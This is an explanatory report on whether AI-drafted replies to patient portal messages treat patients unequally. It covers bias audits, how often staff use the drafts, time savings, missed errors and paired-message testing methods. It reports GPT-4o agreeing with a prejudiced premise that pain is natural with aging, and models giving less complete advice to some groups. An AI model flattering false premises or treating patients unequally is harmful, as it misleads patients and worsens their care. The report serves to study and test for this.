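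In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with 84 pairs of scenarios that differed in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care physicians rated each pair of answers, and they judged the answers biased in 26% of their ratings.

In one pair, the question was whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient with a lot of pain. GPT-4o's answer was yes for both the White and the Hispanic patient. The answer for the White patient included three suitable drugs, how to adjust the dose, and which side effects to monitor. The answer for the Hispanic patient covered cultural factors and fears of addiction but included no drug names or dosing. All three physicians considered this biased. An audit that recorded only whether the model recommended an opioid would have counted the two answers as equal,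 so this result is compatible with the pain audit's.

The 26% is hard to interpret as a rate of racial bias. Some differences between answers could have been appropriate, because a 30-year-old may need different care from a 90-year-old, and a patient with cancer may need different care from one with dementia. The physicians could also see which patient each answer was about. They did not rate two answers to an identical question, which would have shown how often they found bias in ordinary variation between answers.

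Akhras and colleagues also asked GPT-4o 100 questions that contained a prejudice. The physicians found bias in 33% of ratings, most often because GPT-4o had not challenged the prejudice. One question was about referring patients over 85 with cancer pain and included the premise that pain is natural with aging. GPT-4o recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of aging. Patients can hold the same belief about themselves, and a draft that agrees with "I suppose the pain is just my age" could discourage them from seeking treatment.

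### Typos, tone and everyday words

Changes in writing style have produced clearer effects than changes in stated race. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' questions but kept the clinical facts the same. They used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 cancer cases, each with a summary of the last visit and a message from the patient. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each version three times.

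The table shows how the changes affected advice about whether to manage the problem at home. Because rerunning the original message can also change the advice, the figures give only the additional change, in percentage points. The last column covers cases where clinicians' answers showed the patient needed more than home care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
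|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Added exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

A language model wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions, and it could have altered the meaning along with the tone. Simple text rules produced the typos, spaces and lowercase letters, so those rows are more convincing. There is no obvious medical reason why a patient who types in lowercase should stay home more often. However, a language model also classified the advice in the answers, and the models tested are now old.

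The effects also differed by gender. After the researchers added extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. When they removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it, the advice also differed between patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women.

A message's style can affect models and people differently. At Mass General Brigham, messages with exclamation marks were more likely to get a reply from the doctor, while in this experiment exclamation marks made the models more likely to recommend home care. But a patient who sends a short lowercase message could be disadvantaged twice, if a nurse doesn't forward it and the draft then plays down the problem.

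More recent models show a similar but smaller effect. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, each in versions that suggested high or low health literacy (the ability to find and use health information). The low-literacy versions were less structured and used fewer medical terms. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B answered them all, and another model scored the answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

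Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors. But all five models left out more of the important information when the question suggested low health literacy. Their answers scored 0.12 points worse on average for oversimplification, were less complete, and gave fewer concrete next steps. Informal language by itself did not make answers less complete. Questions that cited an authority, as in "According to ADA guidelines", also got worse answers in English, by about 0.12 points, so the models did not simply give better answers to people who sounded educated.

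An average difference of 0.12 on a five-point scale is small, and the gap between the best and worst models was much larger, at 0.79 points. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the missing information affected anyone's understanding or decisions. Still, a consistent loss would fall on patients who may have the most difficulty finding the missing information themselves.

### How much carries over to portal replies

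The treatment and triage studies are relevant to drafts that contain the same kind of decision. If extra spaces can change whether a model recommends that a patient be seen, they could also change whether a draft says "please make an appointment". But a model that gives every patient the same pain rating could still write a warmer or fuller reply to some of them, so the mostly null results of the pain audit are weaker evidence about drafts than we might assume from the number of comparisons.

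The cancer cases in *The Medium is the Message* come closest to real drafting, because the models received both a medical summary and a patient's message. The questions in *MIRA* had no patient record. Neither study included a hospital's own drafting instructions, which could hide or create differences between patients' drafts. For example, Emory's rule against unprompted emergency advice could make two drafts alike even if the model would otherwise have warned only one of the patients.

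Researchers have tested drafts on real portal messages, but mainly to measure their overall quality rather than whether they are equally good for all patients. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* draws on 146,000 conversations in which a clinician had answered a patient's message. Cao and colleagues compared Epic's drafts with those from the Mayo Clinic's own systems and found the largest differences in completeness and empathy, with smaller ones in correctness. Completeness also fell in *MIRA* when patients used fewer medical terms, so a weak drafting system and a patient's plain wording could both make the same reply less complete.

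No published study seems to have taken real portal messages, varied the patient's race, dialect or writing style, and compared the resulting drafts. Until someone does this with a current model and a hospital's actual prompt, the size of any effect on portal drafts is a guess. The evidence so far makes claims about race based on older models hard to sustain, and gives more reason to worry about writing style and the clinic note.

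### When every patient gets the same draft

The same draft can also serve some patients worse than others. In an invented example, 10% of group A and 30% of group B have trouble understanding text written at an eighth-grade level. At a sixth-grade level, the shares are 4% and 12%. If everyone gets the same eighth-grade draft, the gap in understanding is 20 percentage points. Rewriting it at a sixth-grade level reduces the gap to 8 points. A test with counterfactual pairs would find no difference between the drafts at either reading level.

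An early study at NYU Langone Health, *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), raised this concern. Sixteen primary care physicians rated replies to real messages from the fall of 2023 without knowing whether GPT-4 or a staff member had written them. The GPT-4 drafts came from Epic's tool with its standard prompts.

| | AI drafts | Staff replies |
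|---|---|---|
| Information quality, out of 5 | 3.53 | 3.41 |
| Communication style, out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Empathetic, among replies judged usable | 37.2% | 16.5% |
| Average length in words | 90.5 | 65.4 |
| Reading grade level | 8.1 | 6.5 |

The differences in communication style and reading level were statistically significant, but those in information quality and length were not (P = .07 for length). Physicians who rated the same reply agreed very little, and the researchers had excluded messages if judging the reply required outside information, such as test results. No patients rated the replies, so a draft that a physician found empathetic may have been one that a patient would have found tiring to read.

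The reading level comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. The 1.6-grade difference between drafts and staff replies is equivalent to about four more words per sentence. The formula doesn't measure whether a word is familiar. "Take 1 tab qd" scores as very easy, but many patients won't know that "qd" means once a day. Physicians in the NYU study criticized some staff replies for jargon, so the lower grade level may overstate how easy those replies were to understand.

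These results describe GPT-4 with Epic's 2023 prompts. Later readability figures are scarce, and none appear to have been published for drafts from the latest models in a working portal. The very high reading grades in *Dr. Bias* came from a small model without a hospital's instructions. More recent figures are available for length. AI answers averaged 147 words in the 2026 orthodontic comparison, while clinicians' replies averaged 53 and 55 words in the two samples of real messages in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* The two studies used different questions, and a hospital can ask for shorter drafts, as Emory did.

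Patients need advice they can act on, as well as plain language. A draft that asks for home blood pressure readings is little use to someone without a monitor, and "call us during office hours" is harder to follow for someone who can't use a phone at work. A model could tailor the advice if these circumstances were in the record, but inferring them from a patient's race or insurance would be stereotyping.

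Telling the model to write more simply also risks removing information along with the difficult words. Xu and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to match the patient's language but keep the medical content the same, including warning signs and next steps. Averaged over all the questions, oversimplification fell by 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for Qwen3.6-Plus, but rose by 0.05 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hospital that adds such an instruction would need to check the drafts' content as well as their reading level, and check again when it changes models.

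## What clinicians and staff do with the draft

A draft affects a patient's care only if staff use it. Suppose a model omits a warning about side effects from 20% of drafts for group A and 30% for group B. If staff sent every draft unchanged, the gap in the replies patients received would be 10 percentage points. If they started from one draft in five, and their other replies did not differ between the groups, the gap would be 2 points. Low use limits the damage from unequal drafts, but it also limits how much good drafts can help patients who now get poor replies.

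### How often people start from a draft

Most published figures date from 2023 and 2024, when hospitals were using GPT-4 or similar models. At NYU Langone Health, responders who saw a draft started from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the rate rose from 12% to about 20% as the tool improved. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found lower use in nine University of Colorado clinics. Use was lower still among the 30 primary care physicians in *Poetic or Prosaic?*, and it fell over the year.

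The lowest rate of draft use comes from Stanford, after its pilot. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,570 messages to study errors in the drafts, and clinicians had used the draft for only 132 of them.

| Setting | Period | Size | Draft use | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone | Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | Over 55,000 messages | 19.4% | Median 331 seconds with the draft, 355 without |
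| Dutch academic hospital | Mar–June 2024 | 919 replies | 58% | Median 153 seconds with substantial use of the draft, 157 from a blank reply |
| Colorado, nine clinics | Sept 2023–Mar 2024 | 21,323 drafts | 12% | Not measured |
| 30 primary care physicians | Sept 2023–Aug 2024 | 21,073 drafts shown | 11% | Physicians reported savings |
| Pilot in 13 outpatient specialties | Aug 2023–July 2024 | 323 clinicians and staff | 38% | 13 seconds shorter on average with the draft |
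| Stanford, 11 specialties | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | 1,570 drafts sampled | 8% | Not measured |

These rates are not strictly comparable. Colorado counted the drafts staff used as a share of all the drafts the software generated. The rate for the 30 physicians is based only on the drafts the software showed them, which were about a third of the 66,200 it generated. As a share of all generated drafts, their rate would be about 3%.

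The Dutch rate needs even more careful interpretation. Clinicians there started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but 302 of those replies had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some clinicians clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it. In the other 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, clinicians made substantial use of the draft and typically kept most of it.

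Use also varied widely between departments in the same hospital, although they all had the same prompts. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and gastroenterologists in 30%. If two groups of patients tend to write to different specialties, AI will have written much more of the text that one group receives, and a single hospital-wide rate would not show this.

### Whether drafts save time

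Reading a draft before deciding whether to use it takes time. The Dutch clinicians who made substantial use of drafts took a median of 53 seconds from opening the message to starting a reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started with a blank reply. They then spent less time writing, 74 seconds compared with 88. The difference in total time was small enough to be due to chance. Their replies were longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34, so patients may have received more information for the same amount of work, though the extra words may not have added any.

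The best evidence on time comes from a UC San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, because it includes random assignment. In the summer of 2023, 52 physicians volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant.

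The extra reading took only a few seconds per message. In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20% saving in time, so it could have missed a smaller one. The trial was also short, and physicians may get quicker at judging drafts with practice.

At NYU, replies that started from a draft took 7% less time. The researchers did not assign drafts at random, so part of this difference could come from people choosing drafts for easier messages. They also estimated that reviewing a draft increased reading time by 135% compared with reading the patient's message alone.

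By a rough calculation, saving 24 seconds on 19.4% of messages averages less than 5 seconds per draft shown. If reading and rejecting a draft takes more than about 6 seconds, the people answering messages lose time overall. NYU's researchers therefore suggest generating drafts only for messages where someone is likely to use one. A hospital that chose those messages based on past draft use would need to check which patients' messages stopped getting drafts.

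Even the full 24 seconds is tiny compared with the hours that patients wait. Small time savings help patients only if they add up to a shorter queue or lead someone to answer now instead of tomorrow.

### Savings that differ by role

In the pilot across 13 specialties, drafts saved support staff an average of 23 seconds per message and clinicians a negligible 3 seconds. Even so, clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did (43% vs. 33%). A staff member who answered 100 messages a day and used drafts for a third of them would save about 13 minutes a day.

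English and colleagues surveyed 69 people in the Colorado clinics and found a similar divide in attitudes. Eleven of 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly with drafts, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and other clinicians. Nine of the nurses said they could deal with more messages without forwarding them, compared with three of 14 medical assistants. Eight of the nurses agreed that the drafts carried little risk of incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 clinicians.

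Twelve nurses is a very small sample, and nurses elsewhere have reacted differently. In Stanford's 2023 pilot, primary care nurses used drafts less than staff in any other role. English and colleagues suggest each role sees different messages, with the most complex ones going to physicians, so the nurses' greater confidence could be justified. It could also mean they are less likely to notice certain clinical mistakes. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

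No study seems to have tested how these differences between roles affect disparities between patients, so the effect can only be inferred. At Boston Medical Center, nurses answered a larger share of Black patients' messages than of White patients'. If drafts mainly help nurses and other staff, replies to Black patients could speed up at least as much as replies to other patients, without becoming more likely to come from a physician.

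If drafts lead nurses to forward fewer messages, patients in every group could get fewer replies from physicians. Suppose nurses forward 40 of every 100 messages from group A and 30 from group B. If drafts let them answer a quarter of those messages themselves, they will forward 30 and 22.5. The gap falls from 10 points to 7.5, but both groups reach a physician less often. If nurses instead answer mainly short messages themselves, and group B writes more of those, they might forward 34 and 18, widening the gap to 16 points.

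An example from Colorado shows why AI drafting could make replies to short messages better or worse. A patient wrote about "knuckle swallow in the morning" and asked what to do. The software interpreted this as swelling, connected it to the rheumatoid arthritis in the last clinic note, and drafted advice to continue the prescribed medication, try gentle hand exercises and apply a warm compress.

English and colleagues considered this a success, and it could be an improvement for a patient who writes tersely or misspells words, because a nurse who might have struggled with the message now has a relevant answer. But the draft also makes the exchange look complete. The patient did not mention how long the swelling had lasted or whether the medication was working, and a nurse with a fluent reply ready to send has less reason to ask or to involve the doctor.

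More hopefully, if nurses handle more routine questions, doctors will have fewer messages and might answer more of those that remain. NYU's researchers observed that drafts allowed more messages to go to support staff, according to TechTarget. Doctors might then reply to patients who previously heard only from nurses, but that depends on which messages the nurses forward, and drafts don't change the criteria for forwarding.

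### What clinicians would change

Draft use measures whether a reply began from the draft, but not how much of the draft the patient received. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), from researchers at Dartmouth, estimates how much editing a draft would need. Their data came from about 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and a rural health system. The researchers used nearly all of these for training and tested their models on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

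Their method compares the draft with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for matching content in the draft. Whatever the draft lacks, the clinician would have to add, and whatever has no match in the clinician's reply, the clinician would have to delete. Two proportions follow from this:

- **Recall:** the share of the clinician's reply that is already in the draft.
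- **Precision:** the share of the draft that the clinician would keep.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has eight, and two match, recall is 40% (2/5), precision is 25% (2/8) and the score is about 0.31. The researchers interpret the score as how much the draft reduces editing compared with writing the reply from scratch, assuming additions and deletions take equal effort.

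The best commercial configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, scored 0.26. A small open model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.25. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. A low score can therefore reflect differences in clinicians' habits, and many drafts that a given doctor would rewrite may be adequate for the patient.

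The content comparison is more informative than the overall score. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from three small open models given a simple prompt.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
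| Medical plan | 19% | 82% |

The models mostly gave explanations and recommendations where clinicians would have asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The draft attributed the nausea to the medication and mentioned adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

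Some of the clinicians wrote their replies for the study, with guidance on what a good reply contains, so they may have asked more questions than busy clinicians normally do. The researchers' training method raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms to 29%. Drafts from newer models may contain more questions without special training. But if a hospital's drafts still tend to give answers before any questions, the patients most at risk are those whose first message leaves out important details. The Mass General Brigham research on writing style showed that patients from marginalized groups more often send short messages.

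A clinician who has time can add the missing question. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that changing 75% of a draft may take more effort than writing a reply from scratch, and guessed that drafts would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30%. The study didn't measure editing time because the health system did not use the drafts in live care. More recently, Cao and colleagues found that clinicians expected to edit drafts from the Mayo Clinic's own systems less than drafts from Epic's, but this was also an estimate.

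Clinicians can also edit a draft to fit a general answer to a particular patient. In a UC San Diego example, a patient asked about a higher dose of a drug that was helping with weight loss. The draft offered a new prescription and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about a holiday and a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a concern about side effects and asked what the patient thought. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Editing with AI* that much of the editing by nine eye doctors adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations.

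The way clinicians and staff handle drafts could create differences between groups. A doctor who has known one patient for years might add half a paragraph about her history, while a nurse working through a busy shared inbox sends the same draft to another patient unchanged. Testing only the drafts would not reveal these differences.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Hospitals rely on human review to keep faulty drafts from reaching patients. For *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians who had used Epic's tool. Most had no ethical concerns as long as they controlled what went out in their names. One compared this to signing off on a reply by a nurse or trainee. Another worried that overworked medical assistants might "just point and click."

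Physicians may not review drafts much better. Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. The physicians edited 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
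- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one of 20 physicians corrected all four errors in the AI drafts. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and at least 13 of them missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians described the drafts as trustworthy.

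All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. They also knew that no real patient would receive the messages, which may have made them less careful. Still, people who defend review usually assume that a trained reader will nearly always catch a dangerous mistake, and these physicians fell far short of that. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

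In *Editing with AI*, eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, or telling the model what to change. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Sharma and colleagues also saw automation bias, a tendency to accept what the software produces.

Evidence from real use is somewhat more reassuring. At Stanford, error-checking software found an average of 0.27 errors in each draft that clinicians used and 0.69 in each one they didn't, so clinicians seem to reject many of the bad drafts. They were especially likely to avoid drafts that left part of the patient's question unanswered, lacked empathy, or contained another patient's data.

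Errors in the used drafts were more often subtle than those in the unused drafts, such as failing to recommend more urgent care or to explain what to do if symptoms got worse. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because noticing an omission requires a reader to think of something that isn't in the text. But the evidence is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the share involving missed urgency was just 1.1 percentage points higher than in the unused drafts, a difference that could depend on one or two errors.

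The checking software also makes mistakes. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, though the researchers had deliberately included a high proportion of drafts that the software had flagged. The software's findings matched the physician's exactly in 50 of the 100 drafts, counting those where neither found an error. When it had no access to similar messages and clinicians' past replies, its findings matched in only 33. Past replies are a useful reference for local practice, but they are a flawed standard for fairness if clinicians' replies were unequal across patients.

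### Unequal wording, one draft at a time

The Stanford physician marked two of the 100 drafts as biased or stigmatizing. A reviewer can spot an insulting phrase or a stereotype in a single draft, but may miss differences between patients' drafts without comparing them.

Physicians in the palliative care audit saw both answers, so they could tell that GPT-4o had named suitable drugs for a White patient but not for a Hispanic one. A doctor who saw only the second answer might have noticed that it was incomplete and added the missing drugs, or might have considered it thoughtful, but in either case would not have learned from it that the model treated the two patients differently.

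Experience with many drafts would not help much either. In the example at the start of this section, the model omits a warning from 20% of drafts for group A and 30% for group B. If a nurse reviews 20 drafts a day, five of them for group B, the warning would be missing from an average of 1.5 of those five. At group A's rate, it would be missing from one. Nobody could notice that difference from memory, especially while answering messages.

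Reviewers can reduce a gap they don't know about by correcting the errors in each draft. If they used all the drafts and restored a third of the missing warnings for both groups, about 13% of group A's replies and 20% of group B's would lack a warning, and the gap would fall from 10 points to 7. But if a busier clinic handled group B's messages and restored only a tenth of the missing warnings, 27% of group B's replies would lack one, and the gap would instead widen from 10 points to 14.

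It is not known which of these is closer to reality, because no published deployment seems to break down draft use or editing by the patient's race or preferred language. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, and the studies of live use generally reported low adoption and a need to edit nearly every draft. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that researchers there planned to investigate how patients' race affects the text that models generate. That work may not cover what clinicians do with the drafts.

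Anecdotal evidence suggests that clinicians use drafts differently for different patients. A psychiatrist told Hu and colleagues about avoiding AI drafts, or removing the notice that AI had helped, for patients with "technology paranoia." A geriatrician thought older patients would prefer a human. Such decisions may be considerate, but they depend on the clinician's guess about what a patient would want. If clinicians make similar guesses about patients with limited English or little education, draft use could differ between groups even when the drafts do not.

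## Testing the drafting model with paired messages

Clinicians who review drafts one at a time can't spot differences in how the model replies to different patients, so a hospital has to test for them separately. It can run pairs of messages that differ only in a patient characteristic through the drafting model and compare the drafts. Generating the drafts is easy, but interpreting them is harder because the model's output varies from one run to the next and graders often disagree.

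### From a real message to two scored drafts

1. Draw a random sample of real messages that received a draft, keeping the inbox's mix of specialties and message types. Chen and colleagues could sample this way at Stanford because they had each patient's message together with its prompt, draft and final reply.
2. Write a second version of each message that differs in one feature, and change that feature everywhere it appears. If the name changes in the message but not in the clinic note, the prompt describes two different people.
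3. Have clinicians confirm that both versions contain the same clinical facts. Leave out messages where the feature could properly change the advice, as a patient's sex could in a question about abdominal pain.
4. Run both versions through the full production prompt, including the hospital's instructions, the record data and the last clinic note. If the system searches the record, repeat the search for each version, because the patient's wording can affect what it finds.
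5. Run each version several times with the settings that the hospital uses in live care, mixing the two versions in random order.
6. Remove names and other giveaways from the drafts, shuffle them, and have people score them without knowing which version produced each one.

Small, unintended differences between prompts can spoil the comparison. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, describe a pilot in which a model declined the reference version of a request about an invented patient. They sent it again with a note that the cases were synthetic, so it no longer matched the other versions, and they had to disregard two results that had looked like bias.

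Step 3 is hardest when the second version is a complete rewrite, because changing the tone can change the meaning. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians for advice on different versions of each case, showing each physician only one version. They then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the majority's advice had stayed the same. In those cases, rewriting changed physicians' accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no advice without being clinically equivalent. A hospital could also have a second person check both versions against a list of the symptoms, dates, medications and questions in the original.

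### Choosing what to change

The feature that differs between the versions, or cue, limits what the test can find.

| Cue | What a difference would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | The model reacts to a racial label | Whether it reacts to less direct signs of race |
| Name | The model reacts to names common in one group | Whether race or social class caused the reaction |
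| Dialect | The model reacts to how some patients write | Whether race, informality or simpler sentences caused it |
| Language | Drafts are worse in one language | Whether the model misread the message or wrote a poor reply |
| Greeting | The draft depends on the opening line | Whether a nurse would treat the message differently |
| Length | The draft changes when the same facts take fewer words | How the model handles short messages that lack facts |

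Stating the patient's race is the cleanest way to vary it between paired messages, since everything else can stay the same. But as Young and Matthews point out, developers train models to respond carefully to such labels. A model that ignores a label might therefore still react to a name that suggests race.

Names are more natural, but they also signal class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected perceptions of 1,000 names from more than 11,000 people in the United States. Respondents tended to assume that people with names common among Black and Hispanic Americans had less education and lower incomes. Even when respondents knew a person's education, they placed people with typically Black names in a lower social class than those with typically White names.

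Choosing names that suggest a higher class can weaken the racial signal. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers (such as Jalen or Nia) than among those of less educated Black mothers (such as DaShawn or Tanisha). *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings of 600 names for perceived race, education, income and citizenship. Testers can use these to find names that differ mainly in perceived race. However, the ratings come from people, and a model may associate the same names with different things.

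A test also needs several names for each group. In the audit of pain treatment, Gemma 3 seemed to rate most patients' pain slightly higher than a White man's. When Young and Matthews separated the two names they had used for White men, the average difference was 0.13 points on a ten-point scale in comparisons with Greg Baker but only 0.01 in comparisons with Todd Walsh. Had they used only Greg Baker, they could have mistaken the effect of one name for an effect of race or sex.

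Models often don't recognize the group that a cue is supposed to represent. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested whether GPT-5.2 could infer users' race. The model identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only about 10% of the time from dialect and 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list of names. A cue can still affect a model's answers when the model doesn't recognize the group. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to dialect and to standard English differed more than those of the other two models tested.

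The researchers also compared conclusions about race across nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues had significantly different effects in opposite directions. A hospital should therefore report each cue separately, because an average could cancel out two real effects. If it can test only a few cues, message style is a sensible place to start, since it has produced clearer effects than stated race in earlier tests. Another good choice is a phrase in the clinic note that casts doubt on the patient, such as "claims to be in pain".

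### Deciding what to measure

The scoring rules need to be specific enough that two people would usually give the same draft the same score. For example:

| Outcome | Possible scoring rule |
|---|---|
| Advice to seek urgent care | Yes if the draft tells the patient to get same-day or emergency care now |
| Offer of a visit | Yes if the draft proposes an appointment, not just "if it gets worse" |
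| Escalation to a physician | Yes if the draft says that a physician will review the question |
| Omitted safety warnings | Number missing from a list that clinicians wrote before seeing any drafts |
| Reading level | School grade from a standard formula |
| Length | Number of words |
| Warmth | Rating from 1 to 5 |

Testers could also record whether the draft asks the patient a question, since drafts often give advice where clinicians would first ask for details.

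The clinical outcomes matter more than tone because they affect what the patient does next. If someone is dizzy after starting a blood pressure pill, a cool reply that explains when to seek help is safer than a kind one that doesn't. Tone still matters because a cold reply could discourage a patient from writing again.

Gourabathina and colleagues found in 2026 that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, so a draft that recommends more care isn't always better. Clinicians should therefore decide whether each message calls for a visit before they see the drafts. The testers can then tell whether a missing offer of a visit could harm the patient or would only save them an unnecessary trip.

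Adjusting for length can hide a clinically important difference between drafts. Suppose that a safe reply needs four warnings. The draft for the first version of a message includes three of them in 120 words, and the draft for the second includes two in 80 words. Both contain 2.5 warnings per 100 words, so the adjustment would remove the difference, even though the second patient would receive one fewer warning. For clinical outcomes, the unadjusted difference should therefore be the main result, with length reported beside it as a possible explanation.

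Graders may rate a longer reply as warmer just because it says more. Comparing drafts of similar length helps to show whether the wording itself is less warm.

### When the same message gets different advice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce an offer of a visit on one run and not on the next. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this variation by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 each of 16 invented cases ten times in identical form. The model's decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between pairs of runs. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). The researchers gave the model no criteria for advising caution, so part of that instability may come from a vague question.

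If a tester runs each version once and 9% of the decisions change, the cue may have had no effect. The tester needs to compare changes between versions with changes between repeats of the same version, but this comparison is surprisingly insensitive.

Suppose the model offers a visit with probability *p* for version A and *q* for version B. Two drafts for version A will differ on whether to offer a visit with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two drafts for version B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A draft for version A and a draft for version B will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which equals the average of those two probabilities plus (*p* − *q*)². The table shows this for a message where the decision is close.

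| Chance of a visit offer, A / B | Two drafts for A differ | Two drafts for B differ | Drafts for A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% / 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% / 70% | 48% | 42% | 46% |

In the second row, a 10-point difference in the chance of a visit offer raises the rate of change only one point above the average for repeats. In the last row, replies to the two versions differ less often than repeated replies to version A do, even though the model treats the versions differently. Testers therefore need to repeat both versions, and a rate of change within the range of repeats is not evidence of fairness.

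Testers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how freely the model varies its word choices. Setting it to zero eliminated the changes in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but not in a model that another company hosted. If the hospital uses a different temperature in live care, a test at zero would also examine a different system from the one that drafts replies to patients. Taking the majority decision from five runs has the same problem, because a patient's message normally gets one draft.

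Some tests still run each case only once, including MedAgentBench, which tests AI agents in a simulated record system. It allows a single attempt because one wrong action can matter clinically. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) treats that risk as a reason to repeat each case, since one attempt can't show whether the wrong action would happen again.

### An example with 500 pairs

Because an unfair model would change its advice more often in one direction than the other, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. In this invented example, a hospital takes 500 messages and writes a second version of each in lowercase, with no greeting. It compares one draft for each version:

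| | Second version gets a visit offer | Second version gets no offer |
|---|---|---|
| **First version gets a visit offer** | 190 | 38 |
| **First version gets no offer** | 22 | 250 |

The first version gets a visit offer in 228 cases (45.6%) and the second in 212 (42.4%), a difference of 3.2 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs where the drafts disagree. If the style of the message made no difference, these should split about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

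(38 − 22)² / (38 + 22) = 256 / 60 = 4.27

This gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 6.2 points, so the effect could be trivial or serious.

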